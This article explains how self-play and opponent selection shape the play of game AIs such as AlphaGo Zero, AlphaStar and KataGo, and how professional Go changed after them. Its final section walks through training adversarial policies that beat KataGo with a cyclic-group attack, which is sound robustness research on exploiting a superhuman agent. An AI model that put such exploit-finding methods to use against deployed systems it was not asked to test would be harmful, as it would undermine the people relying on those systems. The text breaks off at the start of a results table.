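# How self-play, leagues and populations shape the strangeness of learned strategies

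## How agents learn from opponents, and what counts as strange play

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of its program for the video game StarCraft II, begins its history of self-play with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. Later teams applied the method to Go, chess, poker and the video game Dota 2, and several of their programs reached or passed the level of the best human players.

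People who watch these programs often find their play odd. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1. Commentators found a few moves highly surprising, and some thought them beautiful. The StarCraft II professional Diego Schwimer called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and attributed this to the way its agents had trained against each other. That explanation is plausible, but AlphaStar also differed from a human player in other ways, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary from machine learning and game theory.

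### Policies and best responses

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, such as the position on a board, chooses an action, and may receive a reward, such as 1 for winning the game and −1 for losing it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In systems of the past decade, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, adjusting it so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as maximizing the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

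A policy's score in a game depends on its opponent. The best response to an opponent, or to a mixture of opponents, is the policy that scores highest against it. If the opponent never changes, reinforcement learning can treat it as part of the environment and search for an approximate best response. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it changes as the learner does.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works well in some games. A learner beats a much weaker opponent whatever it does, so small changes to its policy don't affect the result and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. When the opponent improves along with the learner, the result stays uncertain.

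But the method assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. This holds in a transitive game, where every agent has a rating and the higher-rated agent is favored to win. The Elo scale treats chess this way, since the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game (one where each side's gain is the other's loss) splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins over some opponents balance its losses to others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, so how well the assumption holds in Go or StarCraft II depends largely on the size of the cyclic part among the policies that training reaches.

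### Going round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is a purely cyclic game. Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock. The best response is to always play paper, the best response to that is to always play scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, which looks like steady progress if nothing else is measured, but the fourth version is identical to the first. DeepMind uses the same example to explain what it calls forgetting, in which a learner keeps improving against its current self but loses the ability to beat an earlier version.

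In 1951 the mathematician George Brown published a procedure, fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's whole record of past moves. Suppose two players both begin with rock, then follow this rule, and repeat their last move when two replies are equally good. Their records stay identical, so each player is also replying to its own history. Paper is the best reply to the single rock, and both play it three times. By then the record holds enough paper to make scissors the better reply, and they play scissors six times, then rock nine times, then paper twelve times, each run three longer than the one before.

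After 10 rounds the record holds one rock, three papers and six scissors, and an opponent who always played rock against that mix would gain 0.3 a round on average. After 976 rounds it holds 325 rocks, 351 papers and 300 scissors, and the best reply gains less than 0.03. The moves keep cycling, but their average settles at one third each. A player is protected only by drawing moves at random in those average proportions, because the newest best response is still a single predictable move and as easy to beat as before.

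Zhang and colleagues work through an alternative to averaging that also escapes the cycle. The learner solves the small game among the versions it has so far, then trains against that solution. If it starts with rock, it adds paper, then scissors, and the solution with those three versions is already to play each one third of the time. Policy-space response oracles, a family of methods for poker and other large games, build on this idea.

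### Equilibrium and exploitability

One third each is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\pi_i^*$ for that player's equilibrium strategy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's. Then for every alternative $\pi_i$,

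$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*).$$

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their moves at random. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. The value is the average result when both sides play an equilibrium strategy. The strategy does not necessarily gain anything extra from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is zero, someone who plays each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, strong or weak.

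Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. In the definition that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses, the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ is

$$\epsilon(\sigma) = b(\sigma) - v,$$

where $b(\sigma)$ is the most that an opponent can average against $\sigma$ and $v$ is what that opponent would get at equilibrium. Take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper beats the rock (0.5) and loses to the scissors (0.25), a gain of 0.25 a game. Rock gains 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and scissors gains 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The best reply is therefore always paper, and since the value is zero the player's exploitability is 0.25. An agent that always plays rock has exploitability 1. Definitions vary slightly: *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a software library for research on games,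 takes a pair of strategies and averages what each side could gain by switching to its best response.

Nobody can compute the exact best response in a game the size of StarCraft II. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes a substitute, in which researchers freeze the agent they want to test, train a new agent against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, and use the new agent's winnings to estimate what the best response would win. Apart from sampling noise, the estimate can't be too high, so a new agent that wins has shown that the tested agent has a weakness. The estimate can be too low, because the new agent may have trained badly.

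### Where the proof of convergence holds

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's procedure works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. As the rounds go on, the payoff that each player's average strategy guarantees approaches the value of the game. The players may update at the same time or in turn, and may break ties as they like. (Brown had them update in turn, as Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out, though nearly all later work has them update together.)

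Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, so average play converges to it. In a game with many equilibria, average play approaches the set of them but need not settle on any one. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that it never settles if, after players discard moves that are always inferior, one player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive volume and each of those strategies uses every remaining move.

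Convergence can also be extremely slow. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the best reply's gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game, but Wang found a counterexample in 2025. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game in which the gain shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. The game for $k = 4$ has just 20 moves per player, and reducing the gain tenfold takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

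The general guarantee does not hold outside zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a counterexample, a relative of rock-paper-scissors with three moves per player. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes how play that starts near this game's equilibrium spirals away from it and ends in a stable cycle of six steps. Play does converge in some other classes of game. Berger cites a proof for weighted potential games, which include any game whose players all share one payoff. But the players are only guaranteed to reach some equilibrium, which may not be the one a human partner has in mind.

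Training neural networks is very different from the setting of these theorems. Robinson's players find the exact best reply to a complete record, in a game small enough to write down as a table. Fictitious self-play, the version that machine-learning researchers use, trains a network towards an approximate best response to a uniform mixture of its past versions. The proof is a good reason to try this, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work at scale. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play techniques did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

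### Choosing the opponents

Designers choose training opponents in four main ways. They can train each new policy against the latest version only, which is either its immediate predecessor or a live copy of itself. They can also keep frozen copies of past versions and draw opponents from among them. Under uniform sampling, the tenth version meets each of its nine predecessors one time in nine, while prioritised sampling more often picks the ones it still struggles to beat. Zhang and colleagues also describe schemes that draw only from recent versions. A league trains several kinds of agent together, including exploiters, which are trained to beat particular other agents rather than to play well in general. A population consists of many agents that learn in parallel and play each other, often with population-based training, which replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones.

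All four can run without human opponents. Past versions, exploiters and parallel learners add variety, but the training process produces all of these policies, and they may not include the way an ordinary person plays. More variety is also not always better. Balduzzi and colleagues count only differences that affect results, and leave out agents that merely "lose in new and surprising ways".

### Four meanings of "strange"

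When people call a program's play strange they may mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

Low agreement with human moves is the easiest sign of strange play to measure. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses the term "move-matching accuracy" for how often a program picks the move that a person made in the same position. This number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because people choose different moves from each other. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess networks trained only to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to a little over 52%. Neither Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, nor Leela, which learned by self-play, did better than 46% at any human level in the test. So a program that differs from the human move half the time matches people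 about as well as one built to imitate them. For agents that output probabilities, researchers can compare the agent's choices with those of a network trained on human games by using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Play can also be strange because it leads to situations absent from human records, even if each step towards them looks reasonable. This can be measured by how early a game leaves a database of human games, or by how many of its positions, army compositions or build orders have no match there. New human games of Go and chess also leave the database, usually well before the end, so an agent's games should be compared with those. Remarks like Schwimer's are a less systematic form of the same evidence, because a professional is checking the game against a large memory of past games.

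Agents can fail to coordinate with human partners only when the players share some goal. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Both conventions are equilibria, and copies of one agent that train together may settle on either. The agent then gets a perfect score with its copies but crashes when it meets drivers who follow the other convention. The natural way to measure this failure is to compare the score agents get with copies of themselves to the score they get with people. Exploitability doesn't apply here because the players aren't trying to beat each other.

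The last meaning of strange play is blunders that people would not make. An expert or a stronger program can estimate how much a move hurt a player's chances, and a model of human play can show whether a person of similar strength would have avoided it. Researchers can also search for such mistakes with an adversarial policy, an agent trained to make one fixed opponent fail. The adversary often plays badly by ordinary standards. If a champion program loses to an adversary that a beginner could beat, the program has a flaw that people don't have.

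### Why strange play need not be weak play

Strangeness is how far an agent's play is from human play. Exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the agent, who need not resemble anyone it has met. Measuring how often an agent agrees with human moves therefore doesn't show how exploitable it is. Suppose people playing rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each. An agent that copies them perfectly has no strangeness and an exploitability of 0.25. Now suppose two other agents depart from the human pattern by the same amount. One moves a sixth of its total play from rock to paper and scissors, split equally, so it plays each move a third of the time and its exploitability is zero. The other moves a sixth of its total play to rock, taken equally from paper and scissors, so it plays rock two thirds of the time and an opponent who always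 plays paper gains an average of 0.5 a game.

A high rating does not show that a strategy is hard to exploit. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players in anonymous online games. They also state that these games did not directly measure how well it would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and study it. Opponents who met it once, without knowing what it was, had little chance to find a weakness, and even a highly exploitable strategy can have an excellent record if nobody tries the right reply.

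### What else differs between systems

The famous systems differ in at least five respects besides their training opponents, and any of these could account for much of the strangeness in their play. Comparing the systems therefore doesn't isolate the effect of opponents on style.

Of the influences other than opponents, human data probably has the largest effect on how strange an agent's play becomes. AlphaStar began as a network trained to imitate human replays, and that network already ranked above 84% of players. In later training, its designers penalised AlphaStar when its choices drifted from the imitating network's, a technique known as human regularisation. It developed an unusual style despite this penalty. A program that starts from random moves has no such penalty, so if its play ends up less like people's, the reason may be the lack of human data rather than its opponents.

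Shaped rewards are extra points for things other than winning, such as gathering resources or taking territory. They build the designer's idea of good play into the agent. In some training games, AlphaStar's designers rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game, which encourages humanlike play. But a badly chosen bonus can also produce habits that no person would have.

Limits on an agent's interface and speed determine which strategies are worth learning. An agent that sees the whole map at once, or gives orders faster than a person can, has reason to fight in ways that people cannot. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues varied the limit on actions and found that tightening it hurt performance, as expected, but so did loosening it. They suggest that the faster agent focused on refining its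 control of individual units and explored fewer strategies.

In board games, a program such as AlphaGo searches through many possible continuations before each move. This search can change the style of play even when the training opponents stay the same. Maia does not use search because adding it made the network worse at predicting human moves.

Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, determines how long an agent has to move away from how it first played. Each agent in AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips. A smaller project that chose opponents the same way might have stopped while its agents still played much like the human replays they started from.

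To isolate the effect of opponents, an experimenter has to change the opponents and hold everything else fixed. Such experiments are expensive, so there are few of them, and most use simplified versions of the game. Vinyals and colleagues ran theirs on one map with one match-up. Agents trained only against their latest version reached a high Elo rating but were more prone to forget how to beat their past versions.

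## Go: how far self-play moved from human play

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 began by learning from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Comparing the two comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of human training data, although DeepMind changed other parts of the program too. There are also extensive records of professional Go games from before and after 2016, so researchers can check which of the programs' unfamiliar ideas people adopted.

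### The rules

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives points in compensation (7.5 in DeepMind's matches).

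Territory is easiest to enclose in the corners, and most games start there. Over the centuries players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides an acceptable result.

The ladder is one of the first tactics a Go beginner learns. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender extends the group to gain a second, and the attacker takes that one away again. The chase zigzags across the board until the group hits the edge and dies, or reaches a friendly stone that saves it. This can take 50 moves or more, but the players have so little choice that even an amateur can work out the result in advance.

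### How AlphaGo Zero trained

The original AlphaGo had two neural networks. DeepMind trained one to predict human experts' moves and then improved it by reinforcement learning, and trained the other to predict the winner of self-play games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero replaced both with a single network. Given a position, this network outputs a probability for every move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (1). Training repeats four steps.

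First, the program searches. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each following a line of play from the current position $s$. At every step a simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the network assigned to the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already tried it, $Q$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, and $c$ is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

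This lets the search favor a move that the network rated as unlikely. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 0.5. A has had 80 simulations, with an average value of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. The network gave move B a probability of only 0.05, and B has had just two simulations, but their average value is 0.2. Its score is 0.2 + 0.05 × 10/3, or about 0.37, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays high, B will end up with most of the simulations.

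Second, the program plays against itself in batches of 25,000 games, using the same network for both sides. It usually picks the move with the most simulations, but for the first 30 moves of each game it picks at random, with each move's chance proportional to its number of simulations. It also adds noise so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a very low probability.

Third, the network learns from these games. Training adjusts its probabilities $p$ towards $\pi$, the proportions in which the search favored each move, and its value $v$ towards $z$, the actual result. It does this by reducing

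$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learns to guess at once what previously took 1,600 simulations to find.

Fourth, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces it and plays the next games, in which the search starts from better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero trained only against its latest accepted version. It had no league or frozen opponents, although the network learned from the last 500,000 games, some of which older versions had played. Silver and colleagues saw none of the cycling or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. This suggests that cycles mattered little among the versions that training produced, but it is weaker evidence about opponents unlike any of them.

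DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play, and then trained a second network, twice as deep, for 40 days on 29 million games. A later program, AlphaZero, applied the same approach to chess and shogi as well as Go.

### With and without human games

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the newer program also had a better network. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that a more modern network design added over 600 Elo and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

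AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, was a fairer opponent. It shared AlphaGo Zero's network design, learning algorithm and search, but its training started from human games and it kept some hand-designed inputs. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat it 89–11.

The cleanest comparison used two networks of identical design, one trained through self-play and the other trained to predict moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. DeepMind then tested both on professional games that neither had trained on.

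| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-trained | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-trained, twice as deep | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player despite being less accurate at predicting human moves, and Silver and colleagues infer from this that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

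The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for that. A network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's move nearly as often as one trained on human games, and the difference was about one move in 19. The deeper network, which trained for longer, agreed with professionals more often than the first self-trained one. DeepMind changed both the network's size and its training time, so the reason is unclear, but more self-play evidently doesn't always take a program further from human play. Average agreement can also be a poor measure of how different the games are, because one unfamiliar opening move can lead to a game unlike any on record.

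The last column shows that the human-trained network had the larger error in predicting who won professional games, which contradicts the paper's statement that it was better at this. DeepMind gave winner prediction only a hundredth of the usual weight when training that network, so the difference in error may have little to do with human data.

### What it rediscovered, dropped and learned late

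AlphaGo Zero's early progress resembled a human learner's. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, much as a beginner does, and after 19 hours it could judge which groups would survive and balance territory against influence. During training it also found joseki that professionals use, and Silver and colleagues document five of them, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer.

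AlphaGo Zero did not keep all the human joseki (standard corner sequences) it discovered. At 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. At 47 hours, it was a common professional joseki that begins with an invasion at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. Later the program switched to a variation that people had not known. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver recalls that the program discovered all the joseki humans played, then discarded some in favor of its own, which professionals now study. The AlphaGo Zero paper shows only five human joseki, not all of them, but it does show the same pattern.

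AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in its training. Silver and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a ladder's outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, which the ladder reaches only dozens of moves later. A person follows the one forced line to its end, but a search that spreads 1,600 simulations over many possible moves may not get that far, so the network has to learn to predict the outcome directly from the position. For part of its training, AlphaGo Zero therefore played sophisticated Go without understanding ladders, which human players learn in their first weeks.

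### Move 37

The best-known unfamiliar move in Go came from the older program, AlphaGo. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Silver explains that Go players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which by traditional standards gives the opponent too much territory underneath. Some onlookers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

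*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing move 37. It attributes the program's unconventional style to self-play "with little or no reliance" on human games. That is right for AlphaGo Zero, but earlier versions first trained on thousands of human games, as DeepMind (2017) noted when announcing Zero. The program that played move 37 therefore combined training on human games, reinforcement learning, a value network trained on self-play and a search that could promote an unlikely move, and one move can't show how much each contributed.

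It was a strong move, but Silver may give it too much credit when he recalls that it ended up winning the game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) evaluated the game with KataGo, an open-source program that is superhuman in ordinary play but has weaknesses that much weaker opponents can exploit. By KataGo's estimate, AlphaGo's largest single gain in winning chances came at move 50.

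### What professionals did next

If the programs' strange moves were good, people who studied them should have improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They measured decision quality by comparing the winning chances after each human move with those after KataGo's preferred move. They controlled for who was playing, so that a change in the mix of players would not look like a change in skill. Decision quality stayed comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

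One measure of a game's novelty is the first move at which it departs from every earlier game in the data. This move should come later as records accumulate, and for decades it did, but after 2016 it shifted earlier.

The two changes were related. After superhuman programs arrived, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 on the quality index, while these first novel moves improved by about 1.11. Before then, a novel move scored 0.61 below a comparable familiar one, and afterwards it scored only 0.09 below. Novel moves became almost as good as familiar ones, but these figures do not show that novelty improved play.

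Players seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions, rather than simply memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found that move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier recorded game by move 21. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

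Timing alone can't prove that the programs were responsible, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. KataGo learned in much the same way as the programs that professionals study, however, so the index would count mistakes from any blind spot they share as good play. This probably affects only a small part of the result, because KataGo is so much stronger than people in normal games.

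The first moves of the game changed less dramatically. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on each side's first move. The mix of these openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing at its pre-AlphaGo rate again. He also mapped the first 50 moves and found no new clusters of openings after 2016, whereas the early 20th century had produced several. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' result, since professionals kept their usual first moves and changed what they played next.

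### Strategic tension

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change in the character of whole positions. Their measure, strategic tension, captures how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They use KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point, and divide the board into groups of stones and contested empty zones. Then they add a stone at a random empty point and record how the expected ownership of each group and zone shifts. After several trials, the link between parts $i$ and $j$ has strength

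$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $L_0$ sets how quickly links weaken with distance, and $\Delta_i$ is the shift in ownership of part $i$. The bar denotes an average over trials. $E$ adjusts for a group's liberties or a zone's size.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these links. Two separate pairs of groups, each pair linked at strength 1, have a tension of 1, the same as a single pair. If all four groups are linked to each other at strength 1, the tension is 3. High tension therefore means that many parts of the board are entangled at once.

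Cerioli and colleagues added up average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games, using about 150 games from each four-year period starting in 1980. The total was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise after 2008, years before AlphaGo. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise.

They point out that it coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which used tree search without modern neural networks. But those programs reached only strong amateur level, and nothing in the data shows that professionals learned from them. The internet is another possible cause, since Beheim finds that opening strategies have changed faster since it arrived. Some of the increase after 2016 may continue this earlier trend.

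Tension also varies with skill, so it doesn't directly measure how much someone plays like a machine. Beginners produce more of it than random play does, because they fight at close quarters and leave many groups in danger. Among amateurs, it falls as skill rises. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that better play alone can't explain the increase among professionals, and that these players adopted a style closer to the programs'. This is reasonable, although the amateur trend may not hold for small improvements at the very top.

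Games played by Leela Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaGo Zero, have only slightly more tension than those of professionals from 2016–2026. This is partly because these professionals had studied such programs, and their predecessors' games were further from Leela Zero's. It is also because strong, evenly matched players don't leave many groups weak for long. KataGo's games against itself stayed close to the professional level of tension whether it used 10 visits or 1,000. When a 1,000-visit version played a 2-visit version, tension was far higher, and the stronger side won by an average of 58 points.

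Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle weak groups early because they can keep only a limited number of unresolved fights in mind, which would explain the small gap that remains. They did not test this directly, but professionals' errors become more frequent as fights accumulate. In games that were still close, professionals made almost no serious errors in the first 40 moves, but made them on 5–10% of moves in the middle of the game.

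Among skilled players, tension was highest in a set the researchers call "Mixed AI", which contains 200 tournament games between different engines ranging from amateur to superhuman strength. Half of these games ended with a margin of more than 70 points, but tension was still higher than in professional games with similar margins. The engines had not trained together as a population, so the result doesn't show how population training affects style.

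### How much people could learn

Many of the moves that made AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero seem strange were good moves that people could learn to use. Professionals took up new joseki, and Silver reports that moves like the fifth-line shoulder hit are now an accepted part of Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a study that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program's moves matched the humans' more often in later games, and agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public. A professional in 2026 would find AlphaGo's games less strange than Lee Sedol did.

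People did not learn most of what makes the programs strong. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that the world number one Ke Jie, after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Beheim notes that no human has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated only 3,055. Professionals can study the moves that the search finds and often work out why they are good, but they can't run the search during a game.

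## Go: how weak opponents beat superhuman programs

A Go program can be far stronger than any human and still lose to an opponent that a novice can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to download. KataGo, like AlphaGo Zero, learns by self-play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the weakness.

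### Training against a frozen opponent

Researchers had already trained adversarial policies against simulated wrestlers, but those wrestlers were weaker than people. The method in *Approximate exploitability* beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games, but the replica may not have been superhuman with only 800 visits. Wang and colleagues wanted a target that was clearly superhuman.

The researchers froze KataGo's best network from mid-2022 and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary started with a random network and learned from games and search, as AlphaZero does, with two changes. First, it learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it. Second, whenever its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it drew a move from KataGo's network instead of its own. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position,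 but they didn't need to see its weights.

A random player would have lost every game to KataGo's best network, so the adversary began against an early, weak version and moved on to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the final network playing without search, the researchers gradually gave that network more search visits.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It secured one corner and left stones scattered elsewhere. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under KataGo's rules, doomed stones stayed on the board, and KataGo got no points for areas that contained them. KataGo had trained under these rules, so this was a real mistake, but it revealed little about KataGo's skill at Go. Wang and colleagues then barred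 KataGo from passing until it had no legal moves outside its own secure territory, and trained a second adversary.

This adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The new rule about passing was switched off for these games. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more didn't help, so its method seems to depend little on looking ahead.

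These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays Black half the time, the value of the game is zero. The adversary's average result at 4,096 visits was 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, so KataGo is almost as exploitable as someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

### The cyclic attack

A group of stones is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, which players call eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group without two eyes may have to capture a neighboring enemy group before it is captured itself. The adversary sets up this kind of race, and KataGo fails to detect it.

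The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, or cyclic group, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. KataGo could still easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way to escape. But it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring by filling its last liberty, which usually decides the game.

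For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. A human amateur would avoid this blunder by capturing the inner group in time.

The ring itself seems to cause the error. KataGo's developer, David Wu, reported in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that in many of these positions the misjudgment disappears if he edits the board to break the ring, even when the inner group stays surrounded. KataGo also handles similar life-and-death problems correctly when there is no large ring.

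Extra search corrects the mistake only slowly. The move that loses the ring can come long before the capture, and the search tends to neglect that part of the board because the network's evaluation is confident. AlphaGo Zero had similar trouble with ladders.

### Who can beat whom

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats every human in ordinary play, but amateurs can beat the adversary. *Human games*, a page of match records from the project, describes a convincing win over the adversary by Tony Wang, a novice player on the team. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search modeled him as a version of KataGo. The team doubted that modeling him more accurately would have helped, since the adversary also transferred poorly between versions of KataGo.

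Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. The cycle doesn't conflict with the absence of cycles in AlphaGo Zero's training, because no version in that training played anything like the adversary.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that learned by self-play. Those rates are low, but an opponent that loses to novices would normally win none.

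A person could transfer the idea much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before play begins. A human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

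Beating KataGo by ordinary means is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against it and won the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). This time the human had the head start, two stones, which is worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He described the second game as exhausting. The newspaper's account of that game describes him protecting his lead and keeping the board small, and does not mention a cyclic attack.

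### Three attempts at a defense

An obvious response is to train the program on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two forms of this training and a different kind of neural network. All three defenses failed to meet one of the paper's standards, which was that a defended program should not lose a game that a person of ordinary skill could have rescued by taking over at the right moment.

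| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
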